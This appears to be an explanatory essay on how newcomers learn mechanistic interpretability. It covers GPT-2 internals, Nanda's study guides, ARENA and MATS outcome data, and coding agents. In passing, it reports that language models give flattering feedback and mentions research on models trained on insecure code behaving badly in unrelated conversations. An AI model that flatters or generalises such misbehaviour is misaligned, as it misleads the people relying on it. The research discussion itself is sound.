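Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP, and each part reads from the stream through layer normalisation. This subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Before the scale and shift, (0, 0, 4, 4) and (0, 0, 8, 8) both become (−1, −1, 1, 1). Normalisation changes only the copy that the attention or MLP reads, not the stream itself. Normalisation complicates experiments because adding a large vector to the stream shrinks everything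 else the next part reads.

#### Attention

Each of the 12 heads in a layer uses three matrices to compute a query, a key and a value for every token, each with 64 numbers. The query represents what to look for, the key is what the query is matched against, and the value is the information the head can pass on. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one's query with the other's key, divided by 8, the square root of 64.

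The softmax operation turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose the second token in a text has a score of 0 with the first token and ln 3 with itself. Then e⁰ = 1 and e^(ln 3) = 3, the total is 4, and the weights are 1/4 and 3/4. If the two value vectors begin with (4, 0) and (0, 4), the weighted average begins with 1/4 × (4, 0) + 3/4 × (0, 4) = (1, 3). The head then expands this average with its output matrix and adds it to the stream at the second token.

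If a third token had a score of ln 4 with the second, the weights would be 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8, and half of the average would come from a token that the second one shouldn't use. GPT-2 prevents this with a causal mask, which sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so that their weights are exactly zero. It needs the mask because it trains on predicting the next token at every position at once, and could otherwise use the very token it is supposed to predict. Each token can still attend to itself as well as to earlier tokens, although Nanda and Smith write that it can only see the tokens before it.

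In the example sentence, some heads in the later layers attend from the final "to" back to "Mary" and copy the name. The query and key matrices determine where a head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves, so researchers can study attention and information movement separately.

#### The MLP and the unembedding

The MLP works on each token separately. One matrix turns the 768 numbers into 3,072 neurons, four times as many. A function called GELU then leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones close to zero. For example, it turns 3 into about 2.996 and −3 into about −0.004. A second matrix turns the neurons back into 768 numbers, which the model adds to the stream.

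After 12 layers, the stream at each token is the sum of its starting value, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs. The model normalises this sum again, and the unembedding matrix turns the result into 50,257 logits, which softmax converts into probabilities. At the final "to", "Mary" should have a higher logit than "John". Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can hold the last normalisation fixed and calculate how much each head or MLP adds to the difference between these two logits.

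Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, which goes straight from embedding to unembedding. It can use only the current token to predict the next one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". Larger models contain the same direct path, so a researcher should check whether it explains a prediction before looking for a more complex explanation.

### Building GPT-2

Nanda and Smith originally asked the reader to write and train a tiny GPT-2. The reader then has to prepare text, choose the training settings and work out why the model isn't learning, with little to show whether the code is correct. A falling loss is weak evidence that it is. For example, if the reader forgets the causal mask, the loss can fall very low because the model has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict.

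Nanda and Smith later replaced this with the template notebook, which they want readers to fill in without copying and pasting. In *GPT-2 From Scratch*, a learner who followed the tutorial describes writing layer normalisation, the embeddings, attention, the MLP and the unembedding one at a time, and checking that the activations matched those of a reference GPT-2. A reader with a bug in the attention code therefore finds out before building on it. The template also makes some of the decisions a reader starting from an empty file would have to make.

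The notebook is the better exercise for most newcomers. A reader who has already trained the digit recogniser from Concrete Steps knows what a training loop is and can add one to the finished model, as that learner did. Training the full-size model is also possible. *gpt 2 from scratch*, a set of notes on a video course, describes starting the run and checking the results the next morning.

#### Does finishing it mean understanding the transformer?

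Nanda and Smith claim that a reader who can do this "basically fully" understands the architecture. That is roughly fair for GPT-2, although someone can pass the tests by following the video closely. A better check is to predict the effect of a change before running it. For example, the reader should be able to predict that replacing the last word of a prompt won't change the activations at earlier tokens, and explain why.

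Understanding the architecture doesn't reveal what a trained model has learned. *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* (2023) implements the whole model in 60 lines of code, then loads OpenAI's trained weights. With random weights, the same code would produce nonsense. The code doesn't show that GPT-2 can work out who received the milk, or which attention heads are involved.

The architecture limits what a model can learn. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small models without MLPs. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. In these models, the mechanism needs two layers, because a head in the first layer has to record at each token which token came before it, and a head in the second layer searches for that record. A researcher who knows the architecture would not expect this mechanism in a one-layer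 model, but researchers had to examine trained weights to find that two-layer models learn it.

Elhage and colleagues knew how a transformer worked but still had much less success with MLPs than with attention. They called this a major weakness of their work. MLPs hold nearly half of GPT-2 Small's parameters. The architecture also gave them no reason to expect the special coordinates they later studied in the residual streams of trained models.

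#### What newer models change

A reader who has built GPT-2 will recognise the overall plan of newer models but not every part. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from 2025, describes several changes:

- Qwen3 has no position vectors. It rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that scores depend on how far apart two tokens are.
- Several heads share the same keys and values, so overwriting a value can affect more than one head.
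- Normalisation no longer subtracts the mean, and the model also normalises the queries and keys.
- Each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed by separate matrices, one of which acts as a gate.

These changes affect the methods as well as the code. In GPT-2, a researcher can multiply a head's query and key matrices together and study the product as one fixed matrix, ignoring small bias terms. In Qwen3, the rotation and extra normalisation come between those matrices, so no single matrix gives the attention scores at every distance between tokens. GPT-2 is still a good first model to build because it is small and has simple parts, but a reader who moves on to a newer model should read its code before reusing an old experiment.

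### The other resources

The main resource for machine learning is a video in which Andrej Karpathy builds a small backpropagation program and uses it to train a neural network. The video takes about two and a half hours to watch, or longer if the reader writes the code alongside, which is the better way to use it. It is enough preparation for the regression and the digit recogniser. The fast.ai course takes much longer and teaches people to train useful models, so it suits a reader who wants to do machine learning more broadly.

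For transformers, Nanda and Smith list two short alternatives to the video tutorials. Jay Alammar's *The Illustrated Transformer* uses diagrams and introduces attention well to readers who find the matrices hard to picture. It describes the original translation model, which has an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that generates the translation. Nanda and Smith say readers can mostly ignore that distinction, because models like GPT-2 have only a decoder. Nelson Elhage's *Transformers for Software Engineers* explains transformers in code. It is most useful just before or during the notebook exercise, when the reader has to decide what each function takes in and returns.

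Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum is by far the largest item. It covers subjects such as scaling laws and reinforcement learning, which a first interpretability project rarely needs. Nanda and Smith think some of it is likely to be a good use of time, and it is sensible to pick out a topic once a project requires it.

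## How much background do newcomers need?

In the 2025 guide, Nanda gives newcomers at most one month of full-time study, about 200 hours, to learn the basics, though people studying part-time can take longer. After that, he says they should start small research projects whether or not they feel ready. The limit is higher than the 35 to 100 hours he once guessed for Concrete Steps, even though he now assumes that readers know basic Python and introductory machine learning.

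### The list in 2025

Linear algebra and building a small transformer from scratch are still essential. Nanda also wants some probability, calculus, information theory and optimisation, and tells readers not to bother with other mathematics unless they enjoy it. The main addition is four research techniques:

- Activation patching means overwriting an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run.
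- A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether a statement is true.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. A beginner only needs to use one, not train one.
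- Maximum activating examples are the texts on which a neuron or other unit responds most strongly.

Readers should be able to code each of these techniques on a model like GPT-2 Small. They can look things up and get help from a language model, because Nanda mainly cares whether they can correctly explain how each one works.

One of his exercises shows how a reader would use the older prerequisites. The reader has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs GPT-2 on all of them, and averages the residual stream for each group. Suppose the happy average is (3, 1) and the sad average is (1, 2). The difference, (2, −1), is a "steering vector", which the reader adds to the stream while GPT-2 writes new text. If the stream holds (0, 4), adding the vector gives (2, 3), and adding three times the vector gives (6, 1). Another language model then rates how happy the text sounds.

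The mathematics is only averages and vector addition, but Nanda mentions two pitfalls in footnotes. The first token of a prompt often has abnormal activations, so the averages should exclude it, and the result depends heavily on the strength of the added vector. Someone could know all the linear algebra in the 2022 guide and still get a meaningless result without realising it.

Newcomers can also use language models to learn the material. Nanda suggests giving a model the text of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and asking it to write exercises, or explaining a technique to the model and asking for criticism. Since models tend to give flattering feedback, he recommends pretending that someone else wrote the explanation. He uses a second model to check the first one's answer for invented facts.

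### ARENA

For coding practice, Nanda recommends selected exercises from ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a five-week London bootcamp that publishes its materials. The preparation for ARENA overlaps heavily with the 2022 guide, as both include linear algebra, PyTorch and einops. The course begins with an optional week on neural networks, optimisation and backpropagation.

ARENA published an impact report on its eighth course, which ran in May and June 2026. Of the 571 applicants, 27 started and 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 had or were pursuing doctorates, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. The organisers had also tested applicants' coding. Even so, before the course, participants rated themselves on average 5.7 out of 10 on neural network fundamentals and 4.3 on PyTorch, and all but two people took the optional week. Attending it cost them little,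 since ARENA provided the teaching and accommodation, but many able people with research experience seem to feel unsure of the basics.

By the end, those ratings had risen to 8.0 and 7.0. Confidence in building a one-layer transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2, while confidence in mechanistic interpretability as a whole rose from 3.7 to only about 6.4. These are self-ratings, and ARENA didn't publish test scores to compare them with. Still, the gap between 9.2 and 6.4 is plausible, because a week is enough to build a transformer and try some techniques, but not to learn what to do when an experiment gives a confusing result.

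Participants estimated that on their own they would have needed 2.6 weeks to learn the fundamentals and another 2.4 to learn transformers and interpretability. The five-week total is close to Nanda's figure of a month. But most of them had more training than the newcomers he addresses, and some reported getting through only about half of the interpretability material even with teachers present. A month is therefore probably tight for someone starting from basic Python, unless they skip as much of ARENA as Nanda tells them to.

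The job outcomes are weak evidence about the training. Six participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up at the end, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six participants were in hiring processes, and two of those processes came about because the participants were at ARENA.

### How Nanda chooses researchers

Nanda supervises newcomers through MATS, and in 2025 he selected them mainly by having them do research. Applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, with up to two more hours for a summary. They could study for as long as they liked beforehand and use any AI tools. About 32 people then joined a five-week online phase, which ended with a two-week project in pairs. The eight or so who did best went on to 12 weeks of in-person research, and Nanda met each pair for an hour and a half a week.

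Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced the same structure and numbers for the next round, with applications due that December. The general MATS application process is different. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS set a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for empirical research who passed the first stage then took one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a three-to-five-hour coding test, before mentors reviewed them.

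In its call for the 2027 cohort, MATS welcomed technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they could show strong reasoning and research potential. But MATS says on its advice page that only 4–7% of applicants get in, and that the strongest applicants have a record of research or relevant skill. It suggests building that skill through bootcamps like ARENA.

Competition for places at MATS has grown since the 2022 guide. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The minimum background needed to run an experiment may be about the same, but someone with only that background now has a much harder time winning a place. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant to the 2024 programme recalls that mentors were most interested in two machine learning research projects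 and asked little about software engineering or conceptual work.

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS applications, suggests how much background counted for the summer 2026 cohort. For empirical research, half of an applicant's score came from research skills, 17.5% from machine learning engineering, 15% from soft skills, 10.5% from software engineering and 7% from mathematics. Newcomers could apply, but if their research was in a distant field, MATS multiplied the research part of their score by 0.6, which could lower their total by up to a fifth of the maximum score.

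Nanda's process ran separately and favoured different people. Another part of the analysis, *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, followed 23 of his trainees who also went through the general process. Fourteen fell below the general cutoff, but mentors ranked eight of them as people they would take. Mentors also ranked five of the nine who passed, almost the same proportion. Some of these rankings may have come from Nanda himself, so we can't tell from them which method is better.

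### What the success stories can show

In the eighth MATS programme in 2025, five of Nanda's eight researchers had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. By the halfway point, some of them had made substantial contributions, such as helping explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that people can do useful research soon after entering the field.

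This is weaker evidence that newcomers need little background in general. Nanda also listed the backgrounds of 33 people from his four most recent cohorts. Thirteen were master's students, doctoral students, recent doctoral graduates or postdocs in machine learning. Nine were former software engineers, quantitative traders or researchers in physics and neuroscience. Seven were undergraduates, whose subjects he didn't list. So a typical participant in his stream was new to interpretability but already had a good deal of technical training.

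Even the successes of people who had little training are hard to interpret because of the selection process. Suppose 1,000 people apply for eight places, and five go to newcomers. If 500 of the applicants were newcomers, they had a 1% chance each, against 0.6% for everyone else. If 900 were newcomers, their chance was about 0.6%, against 3% for the rest. Five of eight is consistent with both cases, and Nanda hasn't published how many newcomers applied. Those who got in also had pay, colleagues and an experienced supervisor, which someone reading the guide at home doesn't have.

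The lack of comparisons is a problem across the field. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes, including MATS and ARENA, and found that none had published a comparison group or followed up the people it rejected. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were just accepted with those who just missed out, since the two groups should be similar in ability. Researchers could then measure what the programmes add by checking how many in each group work full-time on AI safety eighteen months later. To find out how much prior background matters, they would also need to compare applicants with different training.

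In the comments, Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that MATS deliberately picks the strongest people and tries to speed their entry into the field, and that randomising places would mean worse cohorts when time is short. But Thomas-Walters's proposed comparison uses existing application scores and doesn't require randomised admissions. Kidd also cited a survey in which 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. The survey is useful, but it relies on participants' guesses about what they would have done otherwise.

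MATS's records partly support Nanda's doubts about credentials. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, another part of the unsigned analysis, application data including education and test results explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings across three cohorts. Coding scores predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with those ratings. Coding may still matter, because mentors rated only the people MATS had accepted. If nearly all of them could code well enough, the remaining differences might be too small to affect their work.

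### Early research or longer study

Nanda argues, as he did in 2022, that people find out which gaps in their knowledge matter by starting a project. In the 2025 guide he adds that skills such as choosing a good problem take months to develop, so there is little point in waiting to have them before starting. He suggests projects of one to five days for the first few weeks, then sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project after each sprint by default.

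Nanda's advice suits some readers. In a comment on the 2025 guide, a recent graduate asked how long to spend choosing a research area before learning the basics. Nanda replied that a weekend project would probably be more informative than more reading, and the graduate admitted that they tended to follow links from one article to the next and got less done as a result.

Gabriel Mukobi's *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022) is a longer study plan that goes from software engineering through machine learning and transformers to reimplementing papers, with original experiments last. People who follow it meet fewer problems they can't diagnose, but Nanda would object that they spend months without finding out whether they like research or are any good at it.

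These plans prepare people for different work, so they conflict less than they seem to. Mukobi's is for research engineers. Nanda says his own curriculum is for independent research and is often enough for academic labs, but that most industry labs require much stronger engineering skills because people there work in large codebases with hundreds of colleagues. Someone who wants an engineering job will need the longer plan eventually, but could still do a small interpretability project early on to see whether they like the subject.

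A commenter on the 2025 guide wondered why beginners build on highly technical methods without the background to understand their limitations, and suggested that such work may copy the surface features of good research without reasonably extending it. Nanda partly agrees. He warns beginners away from highly technical papers, expects most exciting results to be false, and says novices often become confident in an idea before they have learned to lose confidence in bad ones.

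Nanda's remedy is to keep the first projects small and disposable, so that a mistake wastes days instead of months. That limits the time lost but doesn't ensure that a beginner notices the mistake. A beginner without a mentor should therefore start by replicating a published result, which provides a known answer to compare with, and leave open-ended exploration until a little later. Nanda recommends both kinds of project but doesn't insist on that order.

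Newcomers can also study too much within the recommended course. ARENA's participants thought the full programme would have taken them almost ten weeks on their own, and much of it covers reinforcement learning and model evaluations instead of interpretability. Nanda marks only a few interpretability chapters as worth doing and tells readers to "prioritize ruthlessly". However, one ARENA participant said the main benefit of the course was the structure and motivation to do the work at all. For someone who tends to lose focus, finishing a fixed set of exercises may be better than picking a few and abandoning them.

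### What coding agents change

Nanda gives different advice on AI coding tools for learning and for research. For tutorials like ARENA's, he wants people to write the code themselves, using a chatbot only as a tutor and never copying its code. For research, he thinks it is a mistake not to use AI heavily. He noticed that his MATS researchers were much better than those of six months earlier, and attributed a good part of the improvement to better language models. He wrote this in September 2025 and expected his advice on AI tools to go out of date quickly.

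An experiment supports the first half of this advice. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group finished the tasks slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance.

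Within the assisted group, people who asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions did much better on the quiz than those who had it write everything. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to these habits, so the ones who asked questions may have been more interested in learning. The study also covered a single short session with a chat assistant, not months of work with an agent. The result is still a good reason to write the GPT-2 exercise by hand.

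Researchers increasingly work with AI agents. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in *You and Your Research Agent* that all its researchers and engineers use AI tools daily. Lessons on working with coding agents were also among the most frequent requests for new material from ARENA's 2026 participants.

This makes some of the 2022 list less urgent. A researcher no longer has to remember much NumPy syntax, and can get a working training loop in seconds. But an agent can introduce tensor bugs that raise no error, and the researcher has to know what the numbers should look like to spot them. Willison (2026) reports that Geoffrey Litt made a similar argument in a talk. Litt said people need to understand an agent's code well enough to keep contributing ideas, and that without the right concepts they can't think fluently about what to do next.

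Data can go wrong in the same way. In a discussion under *The serious people are in War Mode*, a retrospective on the MATS programme of early 2026, a participant complained that Claude was very bad at getting another model to generate a good dataset and at checking its quality. Newer models may well be better at this. But a steering vector made from badly chosen happy and sad prompts will still have the right size, so someone has to read the prompts to catch the mistake.

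If an AI wrote most of the code behind an important result, Nanda advises reimplementing the key experiments by hand before writing it up. A person using agents can put off learning to code for quite a while, but would struggle to follow that advice without roughly the Python, PyTorch and transformer knowledge in the 2022 guide.
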